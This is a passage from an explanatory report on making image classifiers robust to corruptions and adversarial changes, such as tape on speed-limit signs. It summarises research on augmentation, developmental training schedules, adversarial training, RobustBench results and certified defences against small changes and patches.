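where a is any alteration that the scheme produces, c is an example of the corruption and f is the average change in the layer. The researchers made 512 training schemes from all the combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks tended to make fewer errors when their training images included something similar to the test. The measure failed for changes in brightness.

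The formula uses the closest alteration instead of the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mix of motion-blurred images and images with impulse noise, which gives scattered pixels extreme values. When they tested the networks on impulse noise, the error rate stayed low until almost none of the training images were noisy.

#### A test with unfamiliar corruptions

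If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from the old ones by their measure. They adjusted the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets, and settled on this procedure before looking at the augmentation methods' results. The table gives plain error rates as percentages. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of each method's improvement over ordinary training that remained on the new set.

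| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Improvement that remained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment (operations selected by a search) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 |
| Restyled photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian had performed equally well on the old test. On the new one, Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. Methods that produce a wide variety of images generally kept more of their improvement, probably because those images are more likely to include something close to any new corruption. DeepAugment, which distorts images by altering the internal calculations of another network, is one of these methods.

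The improvement varied widely between corruptions. AugMix with DeepAugment reduced the error rate by 31 percentage points on one kind of striped noise but by only about two on a pattern called inverse sparkles. The new set also includes a checkerboard that hides parts of the photograph, which is closer to a partly covered sign than anything in ImageNet-C. On the checkerboard, the combined method, which was the best overall, had an error rate of 49.8%, compared with 49.4% for ordinary training. AutoAugment did better, at 43.8%. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this is because its geometric operations leave empty areas in the training images that resemble the hidden squares.

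Mintun and colleagues' explanation does not account for the results with restyled photographs, which look unlike any of the corruptions. Training on them also helped less on the new set. The researchers suspect that restyling mainly protects against disturbances of fine texture, which are rarer in that set. They also tested five networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, and found no consistent fall in performance on the new set. This supports their view that the new corruptions are not simply harder.

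Earlier researchers disagreed about whether good results on artificial corruptions predict good results on naturally degraded photographs. Mintun and colleagues think both sides could be right, if only some of the artificial corruptions resembled the natural ones.

### Choosing alterations for road signs

This work suggests training a sign classifier on images that imitate the damage real signs suffer. Rotations and colour shifts are unlikely to prepare a network for a dark strip across a digit, because they look nothing like it. Pasted strips, patches of mud, bleached colours, flaking strokes and worn stickers like those in Synset Signset Germany's artificial images should work better.

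Harmful damage may not have to be common in the training images. Suppose a dark strip causes a misreading in 1% of the positions where it could land. If a training set contains 1,000 pictures of speed-limit 35 signs, and the program adds a new random strip each time it uses one, 50 passes through the set produce 50,000 taped signs, about 500 of them with the strip in a harmful position. The experiment with impulse noise gives some reason to think that such a small share could be enough, although noise covers the whole image and a strip matters only where it touches certain strokes.

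A consistency term might work particularly well for taped signs, because the right answer is the same with or without the tape. An engineer would have to exclude images in which the tape makes the 3 look like an 8 even to a person. Otherwise, the model would be trained to give an answer that the image no longer supports.

The test images matter as much as the training images. If the same program simulates fading in both, a good score may show only that the network has learned that program's version of fading. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping whole types of corruption out of training and development. For signs, that could mean training on tape, mud and bleaching, then testing on graffiti. The discarded signs suggested earlier for track tests would be a stricter test still, since nobody designed their damage to match a simulation.

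### Web-scale training

Engineers can also collect enough photographs that most kinds of damage appear in them naturally. In the comparisons of people and models, training-set size had the largest effect on accuracy. Li and colleagues found that by 2025, strong models' scores on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C had levelled off, so the test no longer distinguished well between them.

Those scores may partly reflect familiarity, because web collections contain images like those in ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues cite research by Mayilvahanan and others showing that popular tests based on changes in artistic style overlap with the web collection LAION-400M. This overlap alone does not show how much a model's accuracy depends on the similar images. A direct test would remove them, retrain the model and compare the results.

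LAION-C, a test set with less familiar distortions, provides indirect evidence. Li and colleagues, who created it, used a standard measure of how much the features a network extracts differ between two image collections. LAION differed from ImageNet-C by about 40 and from LAION-C by about 70. The best models still did well on LAION-C, so familiarity with the distortions probably doesn't explain all of their robustness, although visible background may have helped some of them.

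Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that used no special augmentation, one of which was trained on a huge set of loosely labelled web photographs. Its error rate was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the new corruptions, so it kept nearly all of its lead over the ordinary ResNet-50. It was also much larger than ResNet-50, which may explain part of that lead.

A model that reads a damaged sign may have generalised, or it may have seen similar damage before. The difference matters to drivers and carmakers mainly when a new kind of damage appears. Web collections surely include some photographs of stop signs with stickers, but probably far fewer of a 35 sign with a strip across the 3, and the captions may not mention the number. A carmaker would therefore still need to train and test a web-scale model on damaged speed-limit signs.

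### A staged start modelled on human sight

Lu and colleagues changed the order in which a network is trained on clear and degraded images. Babies begin with blurred sight, poor sensitivity to contrast and weak colour vision, all of which improve over years. Lu and colleagues compiled published measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and used them to process the training images. They called the result a developmental visual diet.

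The blur follows visual acuity, the ability to see fine detail. If w is the width of the image in pixels and x is the acuity, where 1 is normal adult sight, the width of the blur is

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x)

For an image 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600 and about 0.3 pixels at normal adult acuity. To add colour, the program blends a grey copy of the image with the original and gradually gives the original more weight.

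Contrast takes an extra step. The program breaks the image down into wave patterns of different widths and strengths, removes the weak ones and reassembles the rest. At age t in months, it removes every pattern with less power than

T = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

where P_max is the power of the strongest pattern and C is contrast sensitivity, which rises from 0 to 1 with age. The constants β and λ set the starting threshold and how quickly it falls. (This λ has nothing to do with the weight in AugMix.) With β at 0.0001, the newborn stage removes every pattern that has less than one ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest.

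#### Shape and accuracy

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and classified 63.0% of clean photographs correctly. A version tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 0.70 and classified 65.0% correctly. A balanced version had a shape bias of 0.83, but its accuracy was about four percentage points lower than with ordinary training. The version tuned for shape had a shape bias of 0.90, close to the human range.

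The three versions differed partly in how long development lasted. Each pass through the images represented four months of life in the version tuned for accuracy, two in the balanced version and one in the version tuned for shape, so the three versions reached age 25 after 75, 150 and 300 passes, respectively. The balanced method also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including vision transformers.

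IllusionBench, which tests recognition of shapes hidden in scenes, is a useful check because shape bias is a disputed measure. The version tuned for shape had the highest score, 36.21%. The version tuned for accuracy scored 16.43%, slightly below a large vision transformer with ordinary training (17.13%). The improvement that did not reduce accuracy on clean photographs therefore gave little advantage over other models in recognising overall form.

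#### The effects of order and contrast

A network trained this way sees many blurred and faint images, which might help regardless of their order. Lu and colleagues tested this by training a network on the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. After the first 20 months of simulated development, the network trained in the natural order had a consistently higher shape bias than the one trained in random order, and this held across three training runs.

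The order therefore seems to matter for shape bias, but this control does not show that it matters for robustness, because Lu and colleagues report only the choices between shape and texture. The natural order also finishes with clear images like those in the tests, whereas the shuffled one still includes degraded images near the end. A schedule that shuffled the early stages and then finished with clear images would separate the effect of the order from the effect of finishing with clear images.

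The researchers also trained networks with each part of the diet (contrast, blur and colour) alone and in every combination. Contrast alone raised shape bias to 0.73, blur alone to 0.41, and blur with colour to 0.44. All three together raised it to 0.85. They trained each combination only once, but the advantage of contrast is large. Earlier researchers had mostly focused on blur. Lu and colleagues argue that strong patterns in an image carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly carry texture, even when both are coarse.

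Removing weak patterns from an image of a sign would erase faint irregularities in the paint or background but leave the black digits. The method might therefore make a classifier rely less on fragile cues that drivers don't use. But it wouldn't remove a strip of black tape, because the tape contrasts with the sign as strongly as the digits do.

#### Degraded and attacked images

As blur increased, the balanced version's accuracy stayed close to that of people in an earlier experiment, while the ordinary network's fell sharply. Lu and colleagues then tested 16 kinds of degradation, including noise, blur, rain, snow and compression. When the degradation was strong, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on faults in image quality. Contrast again contributed most to these gains. Blur and colour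 helped with some blurred and compressed images but did little against noise or weather.

Mintun and colleagues' objection to augmentation applies here too. The training images were blurred, so good results on blurred test images are weaker evidence of general robustness. The same is true of compressed test images, because compression discards much of the same information as removing weak patterns. The training images did not contain rain or snow, so the gains in bad weather are better evidence. The ordinary network had also trained with random changes in blur, brightness and colour, which makes the comparison fairer.

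Lu and colleagues also tested the networks on images with small changes designed to make them fail. Under the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, the balanced version's accuracy was 40%, compared with 17% for the ordinary network. Under projected gradient descent, another standard attack, the figures were 39% and 11%. But these attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store. The results are evidence of some resistance to extremely small changes, but they provide little evidence about how the network would handle tape or stickers.

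#### A shorter staged start

Cai and colleagues tested a related idea with networks that learn without labels. They first used images from videos that circle around about 4,500 everyday objects in ten categories. In the first phase, the images went from nearly grey to full colour in five stages and from blurred to sharp in another five. The researchers also trained the networks to produce similar internal responses to neighbouring frames of a video, since such frames usually show the same object.

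All versions of this training made object recognition more robust. The researchers then used it for only the first 30% of training and switched to standard augmentation for the rest, while continuing to link neighbouring frames. Models trained this way recognised objects and judged depth better than those given standard training alone, both on videos of objects and on recordings from a camera worn by a young child. A carmaker would find this staged start easier to adopt than a complete replacement for standard augmentation. The researchers chose the 30% share by trying several schedules, and another set of images might need a different share.

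Cai and colleagues left out contrast, which mattered most in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Blur and colour may be more useful when a network learns without labels, or much of the benefit may have come from the link between neighbouring frames.

That link could be useful for cars, because whenever a car approaches a sign, its camera records a series of frames in which the same blurred digits gradually become sharp. Training a network to respond to all of these frames in the same way might help it read distant signs. This training alone would not correct a misreading caused by tape, and it could make the network repeat the wrong number more consistently.

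## Training experiments: learning from worst-case changes

Most randomly placed strips of tape will land where they do no harm. Adversarial training instead trains the model on the most harmful small change a program can find for each image.

### The worst-case objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

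minimise over θ: E[max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the image and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. S usually contains every δ that changes each pixel value by at most ε. A common value of ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and white.

This objective removes one reason that classifiers neglect rare damage. In the earlier example, handling a mark found on one training image in 10,000 lowered the average loss by little more than 0.0001. If S included that mark and no other allowed change produced a higher loss, the objective would count the mark's loss of 1.35 for every 35 sign in the training set.

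Each training step begins with an attack. For every pixel value, the program works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves it slightly in that direction. It repeats this several times, bringing any value that passes a set limit back to that limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten rounds of two grey levels each, with a limit of eight levels in total. A pixel that started at 150 could go to 152, 154, 156 and 158, and would then stay at 158 even if a higher value would increase the loss further. The program then gives the network the altered image with its correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Because the weights have changed, the program has to search for a new attack the next time it uses the image.

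Each round of the attack runs the image through the network and works back from the loss to the pixels. With ten rounds, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

If the loss stays small even after the worst allowed change, no allowed change can fool the network on that image. But a search for that change may not find it. To examine this, Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 searches for each of five images, starting from random points around the image. The searches ended with very similar losses and no extreme outliers, which suggests that other attacks of this type would do little better, though a worse change could still exist.

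### Accuracy under attack

RobustBench, a public ranking of such models, tests them with a standard set of four attacks. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes instead of ten. In the table below, the ImageNet figures come from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, and the others from RobustBench.

| Images | Training | Limit per pixel value | Correct on clean images (%) | Correct under attack (%) |
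|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8/255 | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, by Mądry's team | 8/255 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, by Bartoldson's team | 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, best model | 8/255 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, best model | 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 |

The method works against the changes it trains for, but progress has slowed. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 model from 2024 still led the ranking, and Bunzel found no model in RobustBench newer than 2024.

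The scores under attack are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. A model called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.10%. Another defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The best ImageNet model is also a MeanSparse model, so its 62.12% may be somewhat too high.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that, compared with ordinary networks of the same design, adversarially trained networks scored an average of 8.5 percentage points lower on ImageNet, 7.9 lower on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 lower on CIFAR-100.

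For a carmaker, whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on normal signs depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ordinary classifier reads 99% of normal signs and 20% of attacked ones, while a robust classifier reads 97% and 80%. The robust classifier makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 3% of signs have been attacked. Signs altered to fool cameras are surely much rarer than that, so the case for adversarial training in cars depends on either how much harm an attack could do or whether the training also helps with ordinary damage.

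#### What more computing power would achieve

According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, the best models are often very large ones that industrial laboratories trained at great expense. Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far this approach could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on sets of 5 million to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, then fitted formulas to the results. For artificial images as good as real ones, one formula is

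loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains.

The formulas helped the researchers use their computing power more efficiently. One of their models had less than a third as many weights as the previous best model and took about as much computation to train, yet its accuracy under attack was about one percentage point higher. But the formulas also predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments and applies to one family of CNNs, so a better training method could change it.

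### Images that also fool people

The predicted ceiling of 90% led Bartoldson and colleagues to test how well people would do. Their best model had misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team classified those 2,629 images and then the clean originals. Their average accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions.

Assuming people would recognise every image that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. It falls short of 100% partly because some images no longer matched their labels. The researchers used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to judge 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like a different class, such as a horse that most people now took for another animal. The others showed no clear object. McAfee's taped sign would be invalid in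 the same sense if most people misread it as 85.

Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy under attack rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Removing images that people failed to recognise was bound to raise the human score, but the gap between people and the model is about 17 percentage points with or without them. The human figures are rough because they come from only three viewers, who knew the purpose of the study.

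Other experiments have also found that altered images can fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Elsayed and others (2018), in which images designed to fool ordinary networks also misled people, but only when they had little time to look. They also cite Gaziv and others (2023), who fooled people with small changes to ImageNet photographs. People were easier to fool when the changes had been designed against an already robust network. This makes sense if a robust network ignores faint patterns, because an attacker then has to change something that people can see.

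An attack program calculates how each pixel affects a network's answer. Nobody can do the same calculation for a human brain, so the people in these tests saw changes designed for a network. The tests may therefore underestimate how easily a change designed for human vision would fool people. Still, the ordinary network in the table fails on every attacked image, while people recognise most of the images that even the best robust model gets wrong.

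#### How many images a network accepts as a cat

Robust networks may still perform worse than people because they assign far too many images to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started with random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied.

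A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The images that an ordinary network confidently classified as cats varied in about 3,060 directions, while natural photographs in a class varied in only about 10 to 20. Because the network's cat region extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to almost any image, and a small change is usually enough to move a picture of a dog into it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions extended in fewer directions were more accurate under attack, as this explanation predicts. Even in the most robust networks, the regions extended in far more directions than natural photographs do.

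The comparison probably exaggerates the difference from human vision. People would also recognise a cat with a little noise in every pixel, but a set of photographs would not include such images. Each search began with random noise, and some of that noise's variety may have remained in the result. The link between dimensions and robustness across the 18 networks is stronger evidence than the size of the gap.

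### Why the usual limit leaves out tape

A limit of eight grey levels per pixel allows small changes across the whole image. Black tape changes only the pixels it covers, but by much more. If a white sign face has a brightness of 230 and the tape has a brightness of 30, each covered pixel changes by 200 levels, or 25 times the limit. This change is outside the set S, so the training objective does not penalize the network for misreading a sign with tape on it.

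Faint changes across a whole image and a strip of tape can have similar totals, but a network must resist them in different ways. In a colour crop of 64 by 64 pixels, changing each of the 12,288 values by eight levels gives a total of about 98,000 levels. A strip that covers 5% of the crop and changes about 614 values by 200 levels each gives about 123,000. A network can become insensitive to faint changes by ignoring fine patterns, but to resist the tape it must avoid relying too heavily on any small area.

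### Guarantees against small changes

Testing a network with attacks can reveal failures, but proving that it will not fail requires a certified method. One such method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most frequent answer. A small change to the original image shifts the collection of possible noisy copies only slightly, so most of the old and new collections overlap, which limits how much the votes can change.

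If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the answer:

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B. The function Φ⁻¹(p) converts a share p into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value.

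Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies of a sign are classified as 35 and 10% as 85. The radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The strip of tape in the example above makes a change of size √614 × 200/255, or about 19.4, which is 30 times the radius. The guarantee covers a change of only six or seven grey levels across the area under the tape. Covering the tape itself, with the same percentages, would require noise with a standard deviation of about 15, which is 15 times the range from black to white and would make the sign impossible for anyone to read.

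The program estimates the vote shares from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Classifying hundreds of copies of every frame would also take a lot of computation in a car.

Other certified methods calculate limits on how far each layer's output can move. RobustBench includes one such network from 2020. It provably classifies 32.24% of CIFAR-10 images correctly for every change within the limit of 8/255. Attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true worst-case accuracy is at most 0.4 percentage points above the proven figure. But it classified only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, far too few for practical use.

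#### Guarantees against stickers

Gupta and Passerone cite research that lists printed patches and stickers among the most common physical attacks. A certified defence against patches assumes that the attacker can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area, which describes tape much better.

One approach classifies narrow bands of the image separately and counts their votes. Suppose a crop is 64 pixels wide, and the program takes a band eight pixels wide starting at each column, wrapping around at the edge of the image, which gives 64 votes. A vertical strip of tape five pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 8 − 1, or 12, of the bands. In the worst case, all 12 switch from the right answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 24. If 44 bands vote for one class and 15 for another, the first still wins by 32 to 27, wherever the strip is and whatever its colour.

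This works well when evidence is spread across the image, as in a photograph of a dog. Telling speed limits apart is much harder because only the left half of the first digit separates a 35 from an 85. If that half is eight pixels wide, at most 15 bands contain any part of it, and the other 49 contain nothing that distinguishes the two limits. Those 49 could supply a large lead only by always favouring the same limit, which would make the classifier misread the other. The guarantee would therefore be available for telling a speed limit from a stop sign, but not a 35 from an 85.

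Defences that cover part of the image and check whether the answer changes have the same problem, because covering the left half of the digit also hides the gaps that let drivers recognise the 3.

### Effects on ordinary damage

Adversarial training could still be useful to carmakers if it made classifiers better at handling fading, dirt and bad weather. In the 2021 comparisons with people, a ResNet-50 did worse on ordinary distortions the more adversarial training it had. Results on smaller images are more favourable. RobustBench also ranks CIFAR-10 models on the standard corruptions. The last column of the table below shows the difference between the other two.

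| Network | Training | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 94.78 | 73.46 | 21.3 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel value | 85.29 | 76.37 | 8.9 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial, total size of 0.5 | 90.90 | 84.90 | 6.0 |
| PreActResNet-18 | AugMix without the consistency term | 94.97 | 86.60 | 8.4 |
| PreActResNet-18 | The same, with adversarial training | 94.77 | 88.53 | 6.2 |

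The ordinary network differs in size from the others, so the first three rows of the table do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The two WideResNet-70-16 networks are easier to compare, and the one trained against the smaller overall change did much better on both clean and corrupted images. Preparing for stronger attacks may therefore be the wrong choice for bad weather.

The last two rows come from the same research project and use the same network design. Adding adversarial training to AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.9 percentage points and lowered it by only 0.2 points on clean ones. AugMix alone had already achieved most of the improvement, with a smaller trade-off.

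These results and those from 2021 may both be right. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the 2021 tests included changes, such as rotation, that are not among the standard corruptions. The CIFAR-10 results are somewhat relevant to distant signs, which also cover few pixels, but the dataset's ten classes of object are very different from one another.

The kind of network also seems to matter. *RobustART* (2021) reports that vision transformers gained more from adversarial training than CNNs did, including on naturally degraded images. Mild adversarial training, with changes limited to half a grey level, made transformers more accurate on clean images but CNNs less accurate. The kind of damage matters too. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), further adversarial training helped ResNet-50 networks handle changes to an image's structure but not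 changes in colour. If the same were true of signs, adversarial training would do little for bleached ones.

Protection against one kind of attack may not extend to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted only the worst result for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

#### Searching for the worst strip

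The worst-case objective can work without a limit on each pixel. Mądry and colleagues called for better definitions of which images look alike to people. An engineer could, for example, define S as all signs with one strip of tape in any position that leaves the number readable. For each training image, the program would try many tape positions and train on the version with the highest loss.

In the earlier example, a strip caused a misreading in 1% of positions, so a randomly placed strip would cause one in about 1 of every 100 training images. If the program tried 100 random positions on each image, it would find at least one that caused a misreading on about 63% of the images. This would require 100 extra passes through the network per image, but a sign classifier is small and its maker trains it before the car is sold.
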